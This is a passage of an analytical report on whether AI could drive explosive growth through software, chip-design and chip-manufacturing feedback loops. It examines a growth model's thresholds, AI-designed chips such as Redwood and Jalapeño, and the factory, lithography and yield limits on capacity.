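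Davidson and colleagues separate a technological feedback loop, in which research sectors improve one another, from an economic one, in which higher output pays for further research. The two add together, so growth can become explosive even if neither loop would be strong enough alone.

If AI takes over the same share of tasks in every sector, the condition becomes 7.53*f* > 1, so the threshold is about 13%. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues add that 8% would be enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate. Growth responds so sharply because the rounds of feedback add up. If each round is half the size of the one before, the total effect is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or twice the first round, and if each is nine tenths the size, the total is ten times the first round.

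The column also gives a hardware research task about ten times the weight of a task in producing final goods. The condition itself implies five times the weight, and the ratio of nearly ten is between hardware research and general research. Either way, automating a task in hardware research moves the economy much further towards the threshold than automating one anywhere else.

### Crossing the threshold without automated hardware research

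A coefficient can be large without being necessary, so we can test *f*H by setting it to zero and seeing whether the rest can still exceed one.

| Software research | Hardware research | General research | Production | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | on the threshold |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | on the threshold |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.53 | below |
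| 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | on the threshold |
| 50% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 0.81 | below |
| 100% | 0% | 5% | 5% | 1.08 | explosive |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 1.33 | explosive |

Automating hardware research can raise the total above one by itself once AI does more than 20% of the tasks. Given returns of exactly one, automating software research only brings the total to one, even at 100%. But fully automating software research and automating 5% of general research and production gives a total of about 1.08, with people still doing every task in hardware research. Automated hardware research is therefore not necessary for the total to exceed one in this model.

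AI doesn't have to do all of the software research either. If it does 80%, the economy crosses the threshold once AI also does a little over 13% of the tasks in both general research and production. If it does 50%, it must also do about 33% of the tasks in both, or just over 10% of hardware research alone.

The result depends heavily on the software coefficient. If the returns to software research were 0.9 instead of one, the 1.08 would become 0.98 and the economy would miss the threshold. Automating five per cent of hardware research adds 0.25, which would offset a much larger error in that coefficient. The calibrated model can produce an explosion without automated hardware research, but including it adds a margin of safety.

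Automating production alone also reaches the threshold, which is consistent with wider growth theory. Trammell and Korinek, in their review of economic models of AI, find that fully automating production would robustly and greatly raise growth, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed this up but might not cause it on its own. (Korinek is also one of the four economists behind the model here.) They give more weight to physical production than the claim's critics usually do, and a world of self-replicating machines would certainly have changed how it makes chips. But this is a third possible route to an explosion, and it doesn't show that the software route needs production to change first.

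### Six years, or several decades

Crossing the threshold does not determine when the singularity arrives. In the paper's simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, AI does all of software research and 5% of the tasks in the other sectors, and the singularity comes within six years. The other sectors include hardware research, so this result is not a forecast of what software can do with existing chips. That 5% contributes 0.25 of the total of 1.33, or about three quarters of the margin above one.

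With no automation in hardware research, the total falls to 1.08. According to the column, output may take many decades to go to infinity when the total is close to the threshold. Moravec's equation, in which a quantity grows at a rate equal to itself raised to a power above one, gives a rough idea of the difference. The wait for the asymptote is inversely proportional to how far that power exceeds one. If the margin in the condition had the same effect, cutting it from 0.33 to 0.08 would lengthen the wait from six years to about 25. The full model has several sectors that respond at different speeds, so 25 years is only a rough estimate, but the wait would clearly become much longer.

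More automation elsewhere could make up for it. AI would have to do about 21% of the tasks in general research and production, instead of 5%, to bring the total back to 1.33. Even if the asymptote is distant, progress could be fast in the meantime, since software could improve a great deal in the first few years.

The model gives little support to reading (a), that AI as a whole cannot improve fast until chips are cheaper to make. A weaker claim about speed is still tenable: a small amount of automated hardware research could make the difference between an explosion within one product cycle of a fab and one a generation later.

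### What the model assumes about chips

With *f*H set to zero, people do all of the hardware research and go on improving chips roughly as they always have. The economic loop also requires buying more compute every year. In the case that totals 1.08, everything above one comes from extra output, part of which the economy spends on additional chips. The model assumes that it can buy them at the going price without waiting. So chips need not become cheaper to make, but manufacturers have to make many more of them without the price rising. If fabs were full and extra demand only pushed up prices, that part of the loop would be weaker than the condition suggests.

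The model also has no production delays, so its six-year simulation reaches a vertical asymptote. Ord's theorem rules out such an asymptote for a loop with a fixed fabrication time.

The hardware returns of five may not last. Davidson and colleagues take their estimates from Bloom and colleagues and from a 2024 study of algorithmic progress, so the hardware estimate reflects decades when transistors shrank on schedule. If the returns dropped to three, the threshold for hardware research alone would rise from 20% to 33%, and at two it would be 50%. At one, hardware research would be no stronger than software research. Transistor density and compute per dollar moved together when the cost of processing silicon stayed nearly flat, which it no longer does, so using density to calibrate compute per dollar adds to the uncertainty.

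Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for the low thresholds. The basic model assumes that extra work on one task can partly make up for a shortage on another. If AI does half of the tasks in a research project and the supply of AI labour rises a hundredfold, the model predicts that the project will get ten times as much done (100^½ = 10). But if the tasks have to be done in sequence and people's half takes as long as before, the project runs less than twice as fast, however much AI labour is added. Chip research has many steps that more AI labour would not speed up, such as waiting for a test wafer.

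Davidson and colleagues accept in their column that such bottlenecks matter. They describe how a large increase in AI labour would make each additional AI worker less useful, so that growth trails off. They take this effect from work by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. They answer that AI would also take over new tasks over time. If it did so fast enough, it would remove bottlenecks as quickly as they began to limit growth, and growth would still be explosive. The mathematics is sound, but the argument now requires the share of automated tasks to keep rising, so reaching thirteen per cent once would not be enough. The six-year simulation leaves out bottlenecks.

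For the question about manufacturing, though, the model's most important limitation is that its measure of hardware quality combines better designs with cheaper manufacturing, so the 20% threshold applies to research on both together. The model can be used to show that an explosion doesn't require automated hardware research, but not to test reading (b), that hardware itself cannot improve fast until chips are cheaper to make.

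Testing that requires splitting the hardware term in two. If hardware quality is the product of how good the designs are and how cheaply factories make them, then the returns to the two kinds of research add up to the total. A total of five could mean one for design and four for manufacturing, or three for design and two for manufacturing. AI that worked only on design could drive the loop by itself if the returns to design were above one, but would need help from the other sectors if they were below one. We can't infer the returns to design from Moore's law, because most of its gains came from new manufacturing processes.

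## Better chips from the same factories: what AI-driven design can do

Evidence on reading (b), that AI hardware cannot improve fast until chips are cheaper to make, therefore has to come from the chip designs themselves. If a new design gets twice as much computing out of the same area of silicon, it doubles the compute per wafer without changing the fab or the price per wafer.

Designers can do this by fitting more arithmetic circuits into the same area, or by making each operation use less energy so that the chip can run faster without overheating. They can also keep the circuits busier, because AI chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Human engineers already do all of this in every generation, so (b) depends on how much AI can speed it up.

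The work has five main stages. Architects decide which units the chip needs and how data moves between them. Logic designers write this out in a hardware description language, and verification engineers check that the logic does what it should. Physical designers then place the circuits and wires on the silicon. Finally, programmers write kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on the finished chip. AI now contributes to all five, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

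### Two architects and two weeks

The startup Architect Labs used AI for most of these stages in Redwood, an AI accelerator announced around the start of September 2026. According to 凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026), a Chinese version of the company's announcement and paper, two human architects wrote a high-level specification. The AI system then produced the logic, verification tests, formal proofs, firmware and kernels in under two weeks, without human intervention below the specification level. In the third week, Redwood was running a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. When the architects changed the specification, the system rebuilt, rechecked and redeployed the design within 48 hours, except in some whole-chip runs delayed by slow verification software.

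A logic error that verification misses can
 end up in silicon, and fixing it then requires a new set of masks and months of waiting. The Redwood paper reports that only 14% of custom chip projects now succeed with their first silicon, the lowest share in almost twenty years, and that 75% run late. Yet toolmakers advertise up to tenfold productivity gains from AI in design and verification. The paper concludes that AI has sped up individual tasks without clearly speeding up whole projects.

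Architect Labs says its tests reached at least 95% coverage on every block, and that no bugs appeared when the first version moved from simulation to the FPGA. Coverage measures how much of the design the tests exercised. It can't show whether the specification was right or how the circuits will behave once a fab has made them.

The company also projects that Redwood would deliver 1.75 times the throughput of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and drones, and 3.4 times its performance per watt. iXBT's *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the measurements behind these projections. Redwood produced 12.1 tokens (pieces of text) per second on the FPGA at 250 MHz, and the Jetson produced 28 at 1,020 MHz. The company projects 49 tokens per second for a version of Redwood made on a Samsung process similar to the Jetson's.

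Scaling 12.1 up to the Jetson's clock speed gives 49.4, so the projection seems to assume that everything, including the supply of data from memory, speeds up in proportion to the clock. That is a large assumption, because memory often limits how fast a chip can generate text. The power figures, 1.335 watts compared with the Jetson's 2.59, also still need to be tested on manufactured silicon. Architect Labs has not yet completed the physical design, which is for a TSMC process.

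Redwood is good evidence that AI can do the logic and verification of a modest chip in weeks, but much weaker evidence about data-centre chips, which draw several hundred times as much power and depend on stacks of fast memory. Architect Labs also used Qwen, running on Redwood, to find some improvements to Redwood's timing and kernels. The company calls this an early step towards recursive self-improvement, though iXBT points out that it is far narrower than what people usually mean by the term.

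### AlphaChip and the placement dispute

AI has its longest record in physical layout, the stage still missing from Redwood. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google, 2021) describes a system trained by trial and error to place large circuit blocks on a chip. The paper reports that in under six hours the system produced layouts as good as or better than human experts' layouts. Google used the method, later named AlphaChip, in several generations of its AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). For the 2024 generation, Trillium, it placed 25 blocks and used 6.2% less wire than the human team's layouts.

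Outside researchers doubted that the method was better than existing tools. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt it from Google's public code and found that commercial software and simulated annealing, an older search technique, often did as well or better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the critics had skipped pre-training, in which the system learns from earlier chips, and had used far less computing power than the original work.

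The reply gives good reasons why the test may have understated the method. But Google's strongest evidence comes from its own unpublished chip layouts, so outsiders can't reproduce it. For reading (b), the size of the gain matters more than the outcome of the dispute. Six per cent less wire makes a chip slightly faster or cooler, and nobody in the dispute thinks better placement alone would double compute per wafer.

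Goldie and Mirhoseini later founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to automate the whole of chip development and use the resulting chips to run better design models. In the autumn of 2026 it released a language model with 65 billion parameters. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes it as a general-purpose variant of the private model that powers the company's design platform. The company trained it for $32 million on Nvidia hardware and reports strong coding scores, but no results from a chip. So far, its programme shows little more than that investors and prominent researchers take the hardware loop seriously.

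### What AI contributed to Jalapeño

OpenAI's Jalapeño is a more informative case, because the chip has been made and outsiders have watched it run. It is built for inference, or running trained models rather than training them. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed expertise in connectivity and other areas.

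OpenAI (2026) says only that its models accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process". It also invited the chip research firm SemiAnalysis to its laboratory. The firm's account, *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), reports that OpenAI credits AI with shrinking the chip's vector units by 8% and its matrix engines by 10%. If those units filled half of the chip, which is an illustrative guess, AI would have freed less than 5% of the silicon. OpenAI also says that the AI-assisted blocks ran faster and used less power than the initial versions, but hasn't said by how much.

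OpenAI counts nine months of development, from "initial design" to tape-out, while Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring. The longer figure is the fairer comparison with the two to three years a high-performance chip usually needs from concept to tape-out, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. Shan and colleagues see the schedule as a sign that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit heavy spending, pragmatic choices and a very strong team.

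The approximate dates show where the time went:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring and design work |
| Early 2025 | OpenAI's nine-month count begins (inferred from the tape-out date) |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| May 2026 | First chips reach the laboratory (inferred from three months of testing by August) |
| August 2026 | SemiAnalysis publishes test results, with a revised version already in the fab |
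| End of 2026 | OpenAI's target for first deployment |
| Late 2027 | Most of the planned output |

Designing Jalapeño took 16 months, and most of the chips will arrive about two years after the design was finished. Some of that wait is due to capacity and commercial planning rather than the physics of making a chip. The schedule also slipped before tape-out. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI might be building its own chip* relayed a report in September 2025 that the rollout had moved from the second quarter of 2026 to the third at the earliest. Still, an AI that had designed Jalapeño overnight would have saved 16 months out of well over three years.

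Jalapeño's performance is a good test of what a new design can do, because its main die (the piece of silicon that does the computing) is similar in size to that of Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, and TSMC makes both on the same 3-nanometre process. The revised Jalapeño can perform at most 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second per die, about a quarter less than Rubin's 17.5. However, it draws 700 watts per die, compared with Rubin's 900 to 1,150, and OpenAI designed it to run closer to its theoretical peak.

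In the tests, Jalapeño produced more text per megawatt than the best public figures for Rubin, and about as much per dollar. Rubin used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for the large one to check, and Jalapeño did not. Shan and colleagues put the saving from this technique at three- to fivefold. But OpenAI supplied the numbers. SemiAnalysis witnessed some runs, but they were short, single-turn tasks, which are easier to tune for than long agent sessions. Part of the cost advantage comes from Broadcom taking a lower profit margin than Nvidia.

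A first-time design team thus seems to have matched or beaten the market leader without a cheaper or better fab. The revised version, made in the same process, improves performance per watt by roughly another 25%. This counts against (b) as a claim about what is possible. It is weaker evidence about AI, since people made the main architectural decisions and AI's measured contribution was a few per cent of the chip's area.

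AI played a much larger part in writing the kernels. OpenAI writes them almost like machine code, and some are about 3,000 lines long. Engineers supervised the early ones, but a later internal version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote working kernels for an unfamiliar type of model without the kernel team's intervention. In some settings, throughput more than doubled in under two weeks. That is faster than any fab can deliver a hardware change, and the kernels didn't require a fab.

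### How fast human designers have been going

Sales data give an idea of the pace that AI would have to beat. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates that the compute of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures each chip's compute by its peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic relative to Nvidia's H100.

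Factories have expanded more slowly. The industry association SEMI expects capacity for advanced chips to grow about 14% a year from 2024 to 2028. Dividing 2.5 by 1.14 leaves a factor of about 2.2, which must come from AI chips taking a larger share of the wafers and from more compute per wafer. Better design may not account for most of this factor.

But the 14% is the wrong number to use here, because it is a forecast of capacity and covers every process from 7 nanometres down, while the leading AI chips use the 5- and 3-nanometre families. SEMI's forecast for 2025 alone was similar, at 16%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components estimates how many wafers factories actually made in those two families. Its quarterly estimates add up to about 2.5 million wafers in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, a rise of 53%. Over the same period, the share going to the four largest American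 designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) rose from about 7.1% to 10%.

The table below shows how much each factor contributed to the growth, based on these figures. The last column compares the logarithms of the factors, so the parts add up to the whole.

| Factor, 2024 to 2025 | Growth | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers made at 3 and 5 nanometres | × 1.53 | 47% |
| AI designers' share of those wafers | × 1.41 | 37% |
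| Compute per wafer (what remains) | × 1.16 | 16% |
| Compute of AI chips sold | × 2.5 | 100% |

On this estimate, better chips accounted for only about a sixth of the growth. Nearly half came from making more wafers, and most of the rest came from AI companies taking wafers that would otherwise have gone into phones and computers.

Errors in any of the other figures would change the remainder. Epoch AI derives wafer numbers from TSMC's revenue by assuming fixed prices, so a rise in prices would look like a rise in output. The 2.5 is an average over more than two years, while the wafer figures compare only 2024 with 2025. Nvidia also ended 2025 with about 700,000 unsold H200 chips in stock and had written off more than 600,000 made for China. At typical yields, these chips together would have used up to a tenth of the year's AI wafers without adding to sales, so compute per wafer may actually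 have risen by a factor closer to 1.3.

Epoch AI's pages also give different figures for AI's share of the wafers. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives one figure, about 11%, for 2024 and 2025 combined. If the share had stayed flat, compute per wafer would have risen 1.6-fold. But Epoch AI also estimates that the four designers' spending on logic chips grew from $3.1 billion to $7.0 billion. At its nearly constant wafer prices, that requires more than twice as many wafers, so the rising share fits much better.

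Nvidia's specifications also suggest a slow pace. The H100 performs about 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. Its successor, the B200, performs about 4.5 quadrillion, but it has two dies, each about as large as the H100's one. That is roughly 14% more per die, on a closely related process. Figures per chip therefore overstate the gains from design. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance per chip in leading systems grew 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, but this includes gains from new processes and from packages that hold more silicon. For Google's TPUs, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) found that shipments rose by about 65% in a single quarter while their total compute doubled. The average chip therefore became about 20% more powerful, but it may also have contained more silicon.

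Peak arithmetic speed, however, leaves out much of what designers now work on. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li (2026) combined chip sales with measured performance and found that the capacity to run AI agents grew almost twice as much as 8-bit compute, which rose 2.6-fold. Shan and colleagues put Nvidia's Rubin system at 5.4 times the output per megawatt of its predecessor at a similar stage of development. If the newer manufacturing process cut power use by about 30%, which is typical for one such step, it would explain only a factor of 1.4. The remaining factor of nearly four would come from architecture, faster memory, networking and software. Part of that gain required memory makers to improve their own manufacturing, but a good deal of it came from design.

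So the baseline improvement is perhaps 15 to 30% a year in peak arithmetic per wafer, and much more in useful work. People designed almost all of the chips behind these numbers, and Epoch AI's sales data did not include Rubin or Jalapeño. Any gains from AI-driven design will show up in later figures.

### Where a better design has to wait

Redwood's architects could have a changed design running within 48 hours because they used an FPGA, which needs no masks or fab. Testing the same change on manufactured silicon would take months. Jalapeño's first chips reached the laboratory about half a year after tape-out, the same fixed delay as in the earlier worked example. If a cycle takes 16 months of design and six of fabrication, AI could cut it to little more than six months by speeding up design, making each round over three times as fast.

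Memory also limits what better design can do. A chip that generates text has to read the model's parameters from memory again and again, so adding arithmetic circuits often doesn't make it faster. To address this, Jalapeño's designers chose the fastest memory available and gave each group of cores its own nearby section. Better layouts can reduce memory traffic, but the memory itself comes from factories that are already short of capacity.

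Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025 and about 87% of TSMC's advanced packaging. They used only a tenth of TSMC's advanced logic wafers. In principle they could have outbid phone makers for several times as many wafers without anyone building a fab, but they would have had too little memory and packaging to turn them into finished chips. TSMC raised its packaging capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month to 66,000 during 2025. The growth in AI compute therefore depended on factories expanding, but not on their becoming cheaper.

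The high cost of memory also limits the savings from better logic design. Epoch AI found that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while logic dies stayed at 13 to 14%. A design that did the same work with half the logic silicon would cut component costs by only about 7%. Designers gain far more by getting more useful work out of the whole package.

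A new design also doesn't improve the chips that customers have already installed. This matters less at present because sales are growing quickly. If they grow 2.5-fold a year, chips sold in the past twelve months make up about 60% of all the compute ever sold. If every chip sold in the coming year were twice as powerful as planned, total compute would reach 4 times its starting level instead of 2.5, a gain of 60% rather than 100%. If production stopped growing and chips lasted five years, only a fifth of the total would be new each year, and the same improvement would add 20%.

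Finally, the room for improvement is finite. Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve by about two orders of magnitude within the current paradigm, and by about six in total if chips approach Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for ordinary, irreversible computing. Two orders of magnitude are fewer than seven doublings. In the worked example, where fabrication takes a fixed half-year, those doublings would take about six and a half years.

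Design on unchanged processes has less room to improve than that, because Forethought's estimate also includes TSMC's and ASML's manufacturing research. If half of the doublings came from design, it could bring roughly a tenfold gain, and the same loop would exhaust it in a little over four years. At the 2025 pace, peak compute per wafer would only double or triple in that time. Claim (b) would then be false, because hardware could improve several times faster than before without cheaper manufacturing. But unless the factories also changed, the gains would run out within a few product generations, roughly as in (c).

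## What AI can and cannot speed up inside a chip factory

How long better designs can keep raising hardware quality depends on how fast factories can change. An engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States has considered an extreme case in which AI suddenly does all digital office work at ten times human speed. Over the following two to three years, the engineer expects the world's leading-edge capacity to grow by 16.8 to 18.2% a year, instead of the 14% that SEMI forecasts, and capacity for chips of all kinds to grow by 8.4 to 9.1% a year instead of 7%. These rates are 1.2 to 1.3 times the baseline, and the engineer thinks they would hold even if capable humanoid robots also arrived.

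That effect is small. If capacity grows 14% a year, it reaches 1.48 times today's level after three years. At the higher rates it reaches 1.59 to 1.65 times, which is 8 to 11% more and puts the industry seven to ten months ahead. By comparison, human designers add more than 11% to the peak compute of each wafer in an ordinary year.

The engineer has spent over three years putting AI into fabs and is 70 to 80% confident about what holds them back. The growth figure is much less certain. The engineer calls it a guess and gives no calculation, so the reasons behind it matter more than the number.

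### Learning to make a new chip reliably

When TSMC develops a process, its engineers first set up a baseline, a sequence of steps that produces working transistors. They then raise the yield, improve the transistors and wiring, and check that the chips stay reliable. According to TSMC's annual report for 2025, the 2-nanometre process reached the later stages of this work that year, while the A14 process was still at the baseline and early yield stages. Nearly all of this work requires wafers, and the reliability tests are slow because some faults take weeks or months to appear.

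Work that is pure calculation can be sped up a lot. Light blurs a fine pattern on its way from the mask to the wafer, so engineers calculate how to distort the mask to cancel the blur. Samsung and Nvidia both report that Nvidia's chips and software made this calculation twenty times as fast, but neither says how many days that saves. If the calculation used to take ten days, it would now take half a day, but the wafers would still take about three months to make.

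Raising yield depends much more on running wafers. The Samsung engineer explains that thousands of steps affect one another in ways that nobody fully understands. A changed setting at step 50 may cause defects at step 350. The same defect can come from contamination, a drifting machine or uneven material, and sometimes no sensor picks up the signal that would distinguish these causes. Other faults appear only when the fab is running a thousand wafers a day. So engineers run wafers, study the failures, adjust the settings and repeat. At the leading edge, this has usually taken one to two years.

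AI already does much of the analysis in a chip factory. *Smart manufacturing at Micron* (Combe, 2025) describes how the memory maker's models examine 100 million wafer images a week and sort defects by type, which technicians used to do by hand. Micron reports that between 2016 and 2025 it halved its scrap and the time it takes to bring new products to market. It also saves a million hours of work a year, or about 500 full-time jobs.

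These figures are unusually concrete, but they come from Micron's own analysis, and the company must have changed much else in the nine years they cover. Halving something in nine years means cutting it by about 7% a year. Halving scrap may also add little to output. If Micron used to throw away 4% of its product, halving that would give it only about 2% more to sell.

Yield learning seems to be getting faster. Micron has told investors that yields rose progressively faster over its recent generations of memory. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reports that TSMC makes a similar claim for its 2-nanometre process compared with its 3-nanometre one, even though the new transistors are more complex. Neither company gives a figure for AI's share of the improvement.

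Chipmakers have also shortened yield learning by copying. Under a policy called Copy Exactly, Intel made its new fabs duplicate the machines and settings of a fab where the process already worked, so that they could start near that fab's yield. Copying can't help the first fab, which has to improve its yield through its own experience.

Better yield can also raise output only so far. A fab where 80 of every 100 chips work can get at most 25% more working chips from the same wafers.

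### Queues and repairs

A wafer spends part of its time in machines and part waiting for them. Micron's process has about 1,500 steps. If each took half an hour of processing, a wafer would take about a month even if it never waited. Even if AI could think instantly, depositing a film would take just as long, although a better-designed process might need fewer films.

Better planning can reduce the time wafers spend waiting. A keynote summary from the trade fair SEMICON Taiwan describes AI agents at Micron that adjust the fab's schedule by themselves. TSMC's *Intelligent Operations* lists many uses of automation, from process control to carrying wafers between machines. Neither source reports the effect on cycle time.

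The queues exist largely because chipmakers want their expensive machines to be busy. In the simplest model of a queue, where arrivals and processing times vary at random, the average time that a wafer spends at a machine is

time = processing time / (1 − share of the time the machine is busy)

In a simple queueing model, a wafer's total time at a machine, including waiting, is ten times its processing time if the machine is busy 90% of the time, and five times if it is busy 80% of the time. Running at 80% instead of 90% would therefore reduce a chipmaker's output by 11% but halve the time its wafers take. Real fabs have shorter queues because they control arrivals and run several machines side by side, but they face the same trade-off between output and speed.

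An easier way to speed up a minority of wafers is to send them to the front of every queue. AI designers used only about a tenth of TSMC's advanced wafers in 2025, so in principle TSMC could have moved those wafers ahead of the phone chips. In the earlier worked example, fabrication takes a fixed half-year. If priority treatment and quicker packaging cut that to three months, the loop would settle at one doubling every three months instead of every six. This would require a customer willing to pay, but no help from AI. Giving AI chips priority becomes harder as they take a larger share of the wafers, since they cannot all go first. It also does not shorten the processing time.

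Breakdowns lengthen the queues. Micron places microphones near pumps and robotic arms and points thermal cameras at transformers, so technicians can deal with a failing part before it stops production. The company reports that the availability of its machines improved by 4% from 2016 to 2025. If every machine gained equally, output would also rise by about 4%, or less than half a per cent a year. ASML says its support engineers also use AI to diagnose machines at customers' sites, but gives no measured effect.

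Somebody still has to open the machine and change the part. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026) describes a plan the company presented in March for a fab where humanoid robots inspect the equipment. The Samsung engineer expects little from such robots because machines already move and process the wafers without people. A robot that fitted the wrong seal could also cause enormous losses, so fabs would insist on months of trials. Even perfectly reliable robots might add less than 1% to output. The engineer does not consider human technicians a hard limit either, because entry-level training takes eight to ten weeks and full qualification about two years.

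All this concerns robots that maintain existing fabs. Robots that build new ones could matter far more.

### Lithography machines

To print more wafers at the leading edge, a fab needs more extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, or faster ones. According to the Samsung engineer, each machine costs about $300 million, weighs 180 tonnes and arrives 12 to 18 months after the order. Assembly takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation in the fab.

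The engineer puts ASML's output of EUV machines at 65 a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another. The yearly figure is correct, though it fits 2026 better than 2025. ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025 and 44 in 2024, according to its annual report. The quarterly figure probably counts every kind of lithography machine, most of which use longer wavelengths. ASML (2025) reported selling 67 new machines of all kinds in the second quarter of 2025 and 66 in the third.

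Output is now rising quickly. The table covers the standard EUV machine, known as low-NA. NA stands for numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can handle. A newer high-NA type prints finer lines, but ASML sold only four in 2025. The figures for 2026 onwards come from ASML (2026) and its July earnings call.

| Year | Low-NA EUV machines | Change from the year before | Status |
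|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 42 | | sold |
| 2025 | 44 | +5% | sold |
| 2026 | about 65 | +48% | expected |
| 2027 | about 85 | +30% | planned |
| 2028 | about 110 | +30% | under study |

The number of machines sold understates the growth in capacity, because each new model is faster. According to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, the model that made up most of ASML's low-NA sales in 2025 processes 220 wafers an hour, up from 160. In Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Roger Dassen says the machines shipped in 2027 will add about 45% more wafer capacity than those shipped in 2026. ASML also sells upgrades that make installed machines faster, so customers can add capacity without most of the wait for a new machine.

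On the same call, the chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that ASML could achieve both 30% increases by using its existing clean rooms better. AI may have helped a little, since ASML uses it to speed up research and to put production steps in a better order. ASML has also bought about 11% of the French AI developer Mistral, partly for help with writing software. But ASML publishes no measurements of AI's effect, and strong demand from customers explains the expansion well enough.

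Even so, ASML said in October 2026 that its planned capacity would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*. The company was looking for ways to go beyond the second 30%. Gore-Langton (2026) adds in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that customers keep raising their forecasts.

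If thinking were instant, ASML could redesign its production line in an afternoon, but its suppliers would still have to grind the optics and its technicians would still have to assemble and test each machine. ASML also depends on other firms' schedules. Dassen said ASML would stop building one older model once it had used up the parts that Zeiss, the German optics company, makes for that model.

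### New fabs

TSMC says a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach high-volume production. The Samsung engineer puts construction at 18 to 38 months, fastest in Taiwan and slowest in the United States. The engineer estimates that AI could save three to six months of this by planning and coordinating the work better. Bad weather would still cause delays, machines could not be installed until the building was finished, and concrete would still take about a month to reach full strength.

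The gap between the two countries suggests that more time could be saved. Concrete doesn't harden faster in Taiwan, so most of the extra 20 months must come from factors such as permits, the supply of experienced crews and the distance to suppliers. Better planning could solve some of these problems, but others depend on officials and voters. Public consultations, for example, wouldn't get shorter in proportion to how fast an AI system works.

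Construction is not always the bottleneck, either. By early 2026 TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona fab, but Manufacturing Dive reported that the company would install the machines later in the year. Since machines account for most of a fab's cost, a chipmaker that wants to move quickly can put up buildings early and fill them when the machines arrive. This removes much of the construction time from the wait, but the company risks owning expensive buildings that sit empty.

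Besides the Tainan fab described earlier, TSMC expects to open another 3-nanometre fab there faster than its own rule of thumb. It announced the fab in the spring of 2026, with volume production from the first half of 2027, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. That is at most about 15 months after the announcement, so work had presumably begun well before.

The larger change is that TSMC is building more fabs at once. TechNode reports that five 2-nanometre fabs are due to start ramping up in 2026, as part of an effort to double the pace at which the company adds advanced capacity. Each fab still takes about as long to build as before. In the feedback models' terms, the generation time has barely changed, but each cycle adds more capacity.

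TSMC is also getting more output from its existing fabs, according to company remarks posted on the industry forum SemiWiki. Human managers find ways to do this when chips are scarce enough.

### Faster work and better ideas

The Samsung engineer's estimate assumes AI that works faster than people, but not AI with better ideas about what to do. That difference is very important in a fab. For example, a hypothetical process might need six rounds of trial and error to reach a good yield. In each round, the wafers spend 12 weeks in the fab and engineers spend three weeks studying the results.

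| Change, added to those above it | Rounds | Weeks in the fab per round | Weeks of study per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 12 | 3 | 90 weeks |
| Thinking is instant | 6 | 12 | 0 | 72 weeks |
| Better experiments halve the number of rounds | 3 | 12 | 0 | 36 weeks |
| Test wafers go to the front of every queue | 3 | 6 | 0 | 18 weeks |

In this example, doing the thinking instantly saves a fifth of the time. Choosing better experiments saves another two-fifths, and priority treatment halves what is left. The example exaggerates the delays, because engineers start new rounds before earlier ones finish and often run wafers through only part of the process to test a single step. The order of importance probably still holds, because most of each round is spent in the fab.

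Given these numbers, the engineer's guess looks about right as an estimate of faster work alone. Instant thinking would bring a new fab to full yield about four months sooner, and better planning would save three to six months of construction. The total of seven to ten months is how far ahead the industry would be after three years at the engineer's higher growth rates. But the industry would gain those months only once. Capacity would then grow at the old rate again, so these savings don't justify projecting 18% growth over a decade.

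The 18% figure is not a reliable ceiling either. The engineer asks how AI would affect chip production over the next decade but answers for only two to three years, which is less time than it takes to build a fab and bring it to full output. Almost all the capacity that will open in that period is in fabs that companies have already planned. Any fabs they started because of the new AI would come too late to affect the figure.

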